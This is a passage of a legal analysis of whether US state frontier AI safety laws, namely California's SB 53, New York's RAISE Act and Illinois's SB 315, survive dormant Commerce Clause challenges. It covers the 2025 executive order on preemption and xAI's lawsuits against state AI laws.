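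The memo's hypothetical is a North Dakota law that regulates how companies develop AI anywhere, because North Dakotans want AI to be safe. Its closest real case is Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, struck down California's royalty on art resales as it applied to sales in other states. The memo adds that having some staff or customers in a state may not be enough to let that state regulate a company's AI work elsewhere.

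Whether the objection succeeds then depends largely on whether the risk of a disaster counts as an effect within the state. The memo accepts that significant in-state effects might justify regulating out-of-state work. A model trained in Texas could help someone attack California's power grid as easily as Texas's own, so California has an interest in how the model's developer manages that risk. But every other state could claim the same interest in every powerful model. Courts have not decided whether a small chance of an enormous harm is enough of a connection to a state to justify such regulation, and this seems to be the least settled legal question about SB 53.

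Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued against state frontier AI laws in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review in August 2025. Training a frontier model takes months, and a developer cannot train a different one for each state, so a state that changes the training process changes it for everyone. People elsewhere then live under rules made by legislators they could not vote for. Frazier quotes the RAISE Act's sponsor, who hoped to protect everyone in the "city, state, country, and world". Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, later said "The states shouldn't be doing this", which critics can also quote.

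The enacted laws let developers choose their training data and methods. They require developers to describe their precautions, follow them and disclose the results, which a company can do without training a separate model for each state. Frazier's point about training would be a strong objection to a law that did ban certain data or methods.

Frazier also concedes that the constitutional source of the extraterritoriality principle is unsettled. Brannon Denning (2023), writing in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, concluded that after Ross the principle is no longer a branch of the dormant Commerce Clause. The Eighth Circuit's ruling on Minnesota's drug-pricing law shows that some judges disagree, at least about prices.

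### Who decides whether a safety law is worth its cost

In November 2025, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called Andreessen Horowitz's argument "legally meritless" as applied to the state laws named in a leaked draft of a presidential order (*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, 2025). He changed this to "legally dubious" in an updated commentary in December, after President Trump signed the order (*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, 2025). In both versions Bullock promised a fuller analysis within weeks, but the institute does not appear to have published one.

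Bullock reads Ross as generally protecting state laws that do not purposefully discriminate. He argues that the objection fails even under Pike, because the claim that the RAISE Act is unlikely to make anyone safer is a policy judgement. New York's legislature took the opposite view by a large majority, and he doubts that a federal court would replace that view with its own. He cites Gorsuch's remark in Ross that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

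That remark comes from a part of Gorsuch's opinion that only Thomas and Barrett joined, where he argues that judges should not do this kind of balancing. Bullock accuses the objection's supporters of citing the dissents in Ross and ignoring the majority, but here he relies on a passage that fewer justices supported than Roberts's partial dissent.

Courts have struck down state safety laws before, including Arizona's limit on train length and Iowa's limit on truck length, after seeing evidence that the limits did little for safety. According to Arnold & Porter, courts rarely upheld Pike challenges even before Ross, but they often let the challenger gather evidence before ruling. A suit against a frontier AI law could reach that stage, and the state would then have to defend the law with more than the fact that its legislature passed it.

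Bullock's prediction that these laws would survive is still probably right. The challenger has to show a clearly excessive burden, and the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, a duty to publish one adds little to their burden. The law's benefit is also smaller, but it still has some, because a compulsory framework is harder to abandon than a voluntary one when a competitor gets ahead.

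Illinois's audit requirement is easier to challenge. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the state was requiring audits before it had standards or qualified auditors. If auditors have to invent their methods in 2028, a challenger could argue that the audits are expensive and reveal little.

Rubenstein is less confident than Bullock about how Pike cases will turn out. He thinks Ross leaves state AI laws in "uncertain territory" and may discourage legislatures from passing laws that courts would have upheld. He writes that judges can weigh a law's local benefits against its national burdens, but not well, and that if anyone does it, it should arguably be Congress. That is a good argument for changing the doctrine, but for now six justices accept that judges may do the weighing.

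The International Center for Law & Economics, which wants federal authority to displace state rules, interprets the trend similarly and regrets it. In comments to regulators, it described Ross as part of a judicial retreat that leaves disputes over state laws to Congress and the executive.

### Does the objection need discrimination?

Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell University's Center for Law and AI, thinks the argument fails at an earlier point. He told Axios in *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* that its core "requires discrimination by one state against other states". He finds it hard to see a discriminatory purpose in laws driven by public safety, consumer protection or concern about bias.

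This is too strict as a statement of the law, because Pike balancing applies to laws that do not discriminate, but it is more useful as a guide to which challenges succeed. Rubenstein and Bullock give the same example of an AI law that would probably be struck down, one that regulates out-of-state developers but exempts local ones. None of the three states has passed a law like that.

New York does favour its own institutions in one respect. The amended RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", along with Empire AI, a computing consortium in the state. If Columbia and Harvard each trained a frontier model for research and put it online for New Yorkers, only Columbia would be exempt.

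A court could find that discriminatory on the face of the statute, and New York would have trouble explaining why research at Harvard is more dangerous than the same research at a New York university. The practical stakes are small, because most universities can't afford training at this scale and the exemption doesn't protect any New York company from a competitor. A court could also strike out only the exemption, since the Act provides that its other parts survive if one is invalid. Still, the exemption was an avoidable mistake in a law that otherwise treats everyone alike.

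### Can a company follow different rules in different states?

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (January 2026) argued against the idea that the internet has no borders. The Harvard Law Review published the essay on its blog under its own name.

The essay argues that Pataki's factual premise no longer holds, because companies can now locate their users, verify their identities and switch features on or off by state. It cites Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages and acknowledged how much the internet had changed since its early cases. If companies can adapt their services to each state, burdens that once looked excessive may now be incidental.

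Paxton was a First Amendment case about checking ages, so it supports this argument only by analogy. The underlying point about technology is sound, and Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh had already examined it in *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. They started from the principle that the Constitution presumptively leaves states in control of what happens within their borders.

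The tailoring argument works well for a rule about what a chatbot may tell users in Texas, but badly for downloadable models. It also works badly for safety frameworks, because a company cannot secure a model against theft in California alone. The Harvard essay's claim that state AI laws do not require uniform national choices is therefore doubtful for frontier laws, though it may hold for the consumer and civil rights laws the essay mostly covers.

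The states' better answer is that a company has little need to tailor anything if the rules match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. A single framework could satisfy all three states. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. All three laws also let a company meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one.

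These laws do not conflict in the way the mudguard rules in Bibb did. That could change as more states legislate. New York's regulator can add its own reporting requirements, and if twenty states each required a different kind of audit, a challenger would have much better evidence of burden than exists now.

### Frazier's obstruction doctrine

Frazier has since proposed a different way to challenge state laws. In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Cato Institute, July 28, 2026), he argues that courts should first ask whether a law undermines the conditions the Constitution sets for a working union, and then ask about discrimination and excessive burdens. He writes that the distinction matters considerably now that Ross has narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause, which comes close to admitting that the existing doctrine may not be enough.

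Frazier bases the idea on Buck v. Kuykendall (1925), in which Justice Louis Brandeis distinguished laws that burden interstate commerce from laws that obstruct it. Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland, Oregon, because other companies already served the route. The case is an awkward precedent for attacking a safety law, because Brandeis stressed that the state's main purpose was to prevent competition, not to make the roads safer.

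The filing duties in New York and Illinois come closest to what Washington did. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement and payment towards the regulator's costs. This partly supports William Jay's worry about states demanding permission. But the condition applies only to activity in the state, and New York's law does not expressly allow officials to reject a company because the market has enough developers.

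### Three developers under the enacted laws

If a small company in Washington State publishes its models for anyone to download but has not trained one with more than 10^26 operations, none of the three laws applies to it and it has nothing to challenge. Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would probably not change that, because California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used".

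Suppose the company does cross the computing threshold, with revenue of $50 million. It would have to publish the short report on each model and report critical incidents, but it would need no framework or audit. Local companies of its size have the same duties, so the anti-discrimination principle gives it no help. Under Pike, it could truthfully argue that it can't keep a downloadable model out of any state, but its burden would be little more than a web page. Extraterritoriality would be a better argument against SB 53 if the company had no business in California. Even then, a court might find that it had suffered no injury, since California's penalties don't apply to it. (A California employee could still sue it for retaliating against a whistleblower.)

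If the company were instead based in Texas and had revenue of $2 billion, it would have to write a framework, send regular risk summaries, make filings in New York and Illinois, and pay for an Illinois audit every year from 2028. It would struggle to persuade a judge that these costs are clearly excessive for a business of its size when the stated benefit is preventing mass casualties. If it sells in all three states, its extraterritoriality claim would also be weak for most of these duties.

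The objection is strongest when a state law reaches work done entirely in another state. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. As written, this covers an unreleased model that only employees in Austin, Texas, can use. New York's Act would not cover that model, because nobody develops, deploys or operates it in New York.

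The claim is even stronger if the company has no staff or customers in California, though few companies with $2 billion in revenue would give up that market. Such a company could not escape SB 53 by leaving the state, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers think laws of this kind are among the most open to attack under Pike. California could ask the court to read the statute as covering only developers with some link to the state, although SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally. Even if the company won, its victory would be narrow, because the statute provides that its other applications survive if a court invalidates one.

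A developer based in San Francisco has almost no case against SB 53, because California is regulating work done within its borders and the law gives local companies no advantage over rivals elsewhere. In New York and Illinois, the same developer counts as an out-of-state company. But it already has a framework because of SB 53, so it could probably challenge only what those states add, mainly filings, fees, the audit and faster incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known Californian developers, are also unlikely to sue over SB 315, the strictest of the three laws, because both supported it.

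## The objection in federal policy and in court, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made the objection part of federal policy. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It complains that fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups, that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders, impinging on interstate commerce". The last complaint restates the extraterritoriality principle without mentioning that lawyers dispute it.

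A president cannot displace state law by executive order, and Trump did not try to. Bullock explained that such an order can only announce a policy and tell federal officials how to pursue it. Trump directed officials to use lawsuits, funding conditions, agency proceedings and a proposal to Congress.

### The task force and the missing list

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The first ground he listed was unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, ahead of conflict with existing federal regulations. The attorney general created the task force in a January 9 memo to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeated the interstate commerce ground. Bullock expected the task force to find few laws to challenge, because companies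 could already sue over costly state laws and he knew of no suit against the most notable ones.

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify those the task force should consider challenging. The list had to include at least laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The second category could include frontier AI laws, which consist largely of disclosure duties.

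States on the list would lose access to part of a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, the "non-deployment" money they had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock puts this money at more than $21 billion and thinks the funding threats could influence state legislatures more than anything else in the order. But he cites two analysts who pointed out that California and New York, the first two states to pass frontier AI laws, can afford to forgo the money, while poorer conservative states with large rural populations cannot.

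A draft that leaked in November had attacked California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed order leaves out both passages and names only Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Bullock took this as a small change of direction, and went from thinking it virtually certain that the administration would target SB 53 to thinking it probable.

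Sources disagree about whether the Commerce Department published its list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* claims that the department published it on March 11 and that it names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Colorado law and AB 2013, a California law on training data. This is probably wrong. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the department had neither finished nor announced the list, and the law firm Proskauer also found no public version when it wrote *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* that spring. Perault and Ramaswamy, who would have had good reason to cite the list, wrote in mid-April as if officials had yet to produce it.

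It is less clear whether the department has published the list since then. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported on September 30 that six senators were still pressing the department for guidance on the broadband money. Trump had ordered a notice on that money by the same March deadline and tied it to the list. The guidance could be late for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the list is late too. Two Republican congressmen, one from Colorado and one from New York, wrote to the commerce secretary in February to complain about the Colorado law and the RAISE Act, but there is no good evidence that the federal government has officially named SB 53 or the RAISE Act as onerous.

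The delay also postpones another deadline in the order. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission must start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models, one that would preempt conflicting state laws.

### xAI's case against Colorado

The first real test of the objection began in Colorado. The state's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, legislators could not agree on how to revise the law and only postponed it, eventually to June 30, 2026.

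On April 9, 2026, xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six claims based on the Commerce Clause, free speech, due process and equal protection.

xAI made two arguments under the Commerce Clause. As the law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarises them in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the first was that SB 24-205 applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever a company developed or deployed it. The second was that the law failed Pike balancing. xAI is a Nevada company with headquarters in Palo Alto, and it pleaded that it had no offices in Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

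Mealey's reports in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* that the first claim also invokes the "horizontal separation of powers", a phrase the company's lawyers evidently took from Gorsuch's footnote in Ross. xAI can fall back on that argument if the judge rejects the Commerce Clause as a basis for the claim.

Even so, the first claim looked hard to win. SB 24-205 covered only people doing business in Colorado, which a company can do without an office there. Federal judges in Colorado must follow the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals, which upheld the state's renewable-energy quota in Energy and Environment Legal Institute v. Epel (2015). Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote the opinion, which confined the old extraterritoriality cases to laws that control prices. The Eighth Circuit's drug-pricing decision does not bind a Colorado judge, and it concerned prices in any case.

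xAI's Pike claim had more support than a similar claim against a frontier AI law would. xAI said it might have to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok to comply, which would cost far more than publishing a safety framework and would affect users everywhere. But protecting residents from discrimination in jobs and loans is a familiar local interest, and its benefits are less speculative than those of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

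### Intervention, pause and repeal

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, but it argued only that SB 24-205 violated the Equal Protection Clause and did not raise the interstate commerce objection that Trump had listed first. It argued that the law made companies guard against unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This appears to be the first time since the executive order that the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

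The department may have had a procedural reason for its choice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is important. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico relied on that right when he let the department join the same day. The Act gives no such right in Commerce Clause cases. The department's choice therefore does not show that its lawyers thought the Commerce Clause claims were weak, though it did not support them either.

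All three parties then agreed to a pause, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved on April 27. Under his order, the Colorado attorney general may not bring an enforcement action or even open an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session. xAI must make its request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a replacement law would also start the 28 days, but the order mentions only the rules.)

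Less than three weeks later, on May 14, Colorado repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which requires compliance from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing more on the real-world results of AI systems and less on the technology itself. That moves Colorado somewhat closer to the division between development and use that Andreessen Horowitz wants. The suit may have hurried the legislators, but they had been trying to revise the law long before xAI sued.

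Colorado scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). As of November 16, the docket still showed no injunction request, and its only new entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

No judge has considered xAI's Commerce Clause claims. The company will presumably have to amend its complaint because the law it challenged no longer exists, and its claim about out-of-state reach will depend on the wording of the new law. Jena Griswold, who won the November election for Colorado attorney general, will take over the state's defense.

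### The suits that left the Commerce Clause out

xAI has sued over at least two other state AI laws, in both cases without a Commerce Clause claim. In late 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, as Simpson describes in *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. AB 2013 regulates development more directly than SB 53 does, so it might seem a natural target for the objection. But xAI has its headquarters in California, so the objection would have done it little good there.

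The other suit concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to produce realistic nude images from pictures of real people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on July 27, 2026, relying only on the First Amendment. It did not use the extraterritoriality principle, even though Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where that principle had its most important recent success. However, a ban on what a service may produce for people in Minnesota differs greatly from control over sales in other states.

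The court refused a preliminary injunction on September 4 without discussing whether the ban was constitutional. It faulted xAI for waiting almost three months after the governor signed the law and then asking for emergency relief three days before it took effect. xAI appealed.

After that ruling, waiting could hurt a company's chances of blocking the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 before they take effect in January 2027. Both laws had been signed by early July, so a company that asked for an emergency order in December would have to explain a longer delay than xAI's, though it could still bring an ordinary suit.

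None of these cases challenges a frontier AI law. xAI sued California over its training-data law but not over SB 53, which very likely covers the company.

### The evidence that courts lack

Five days after xAI sued Colorado, Ramaswamy and Perault published their essay on the difficulty of Pike balancing. They called discrimination the least likely fault in a state AI law and the role of extraterritoriality unsettled. Much of the objection therefore depends on Pike, and they think judges have almost nothing to base that balancing on.

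They point out that the Court in Pike gave no way to measure a law's burdens or its benefits, and that later courts have not settled how far the burdens must exceed the benefits. A cost of $2 for every $1 of benefit might not be "clearly excessive", but it is unclear whether $3 or $4 would be. It is also unclear how a judge should compare a fragmented market with better cybersecurity.

Most of their remedies would have governments produce the missing evidence. Legislators would attach to each AI bill an estimate of its costs, evidence of the harm it addresses, and the less burdensome options they had rejected. A government office would check every six to twelve months whether the predictions had come true. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations for the White House, would publish cost-benefit analyses of state laws that the attorney general or commerce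 secretary had singled out. Companies could report their costs anonymously through a Commerce Department website, and states could test rules in pilot programmes.

Federal lawyers would bring this material to court in "statements of interest". The attorney general of the state that passed the law would file evidence of its benefits, and attorneys general of other states would document its costs to their residents. Judges would get training in economics.

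The legislative statements seem the most useful of these ideas, and Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that a good record could help a law survive. The federal analyses would be less convincing. The White House has already declared that it wants to curb state AI laws, so a judge would have reason to be wary of its estimates. Anonymous cost reports would also be less convincing, because a state could not question the companies behind them.

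The essay also concedes a good deal about the September 2025 argument, which depends on a court making this comparison and finding the burdens excessive. The challenger bears the burden of proof, so the state should usually win if neither side has good numbers. The essay's warning that bad laws will survive and good ones will fall wrongly treats the lack of data as equally dangerous to both sides.

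This advantage may not last. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a large developer should now know what compliance costs and could tell a court. California can cite anything useful that the frameworks and incident reports have revealed. Neither side had that evidence when Perault and Ramaswamy first made their case.

### What Congress could do that judges cannot

Trump's order also called for a federal law to preempt state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The White House released its proposal on March 20, 2026 and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to Proskauer. Axios called the four-page document closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and expected Republicans to struggle to turn all of it into one bill that could win Democratic votes. By mid-June Congress had stalled, as Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*,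 and states were still passing laws. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to start again with the members elected in November.

Unlike a court, Congress can displace state rules on interstate commerce without showing that they impose an excessive burden or reach into other states. If its members think states should regulate only the use of AI, they can enact that limit as a matter of policy. A judge would have to find the limit in the Constitution or in earlier cases, and neither contains it.

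Car regulation, Frazier's own comparison, shows how this can work, because Congress created much of the arrangement he describes. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 provided for federal safety standards for new vehicles. It bars states from imposing a different standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only where a federal standard is in force, so Congress did not remove state rules without providing for federal ones. States still license drivers and set speed limits.

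An AI statute would need to define the line carefully. A duty to publish a safety framework before releasing a model could count as regulating development or only the release. Liability for a company whose hiring software discriminates could fall on either side. Trump's order sorts state laws by subject, so it does not solve this problem. It tells his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or states' own use of AI, or most of those on data centres.

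To preempt state law, Congress would also have to regulate private parties rather than state legislatures, for instance by giving developers a right to release any model that meets a federal standard. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not order states to pass or not pass laws.
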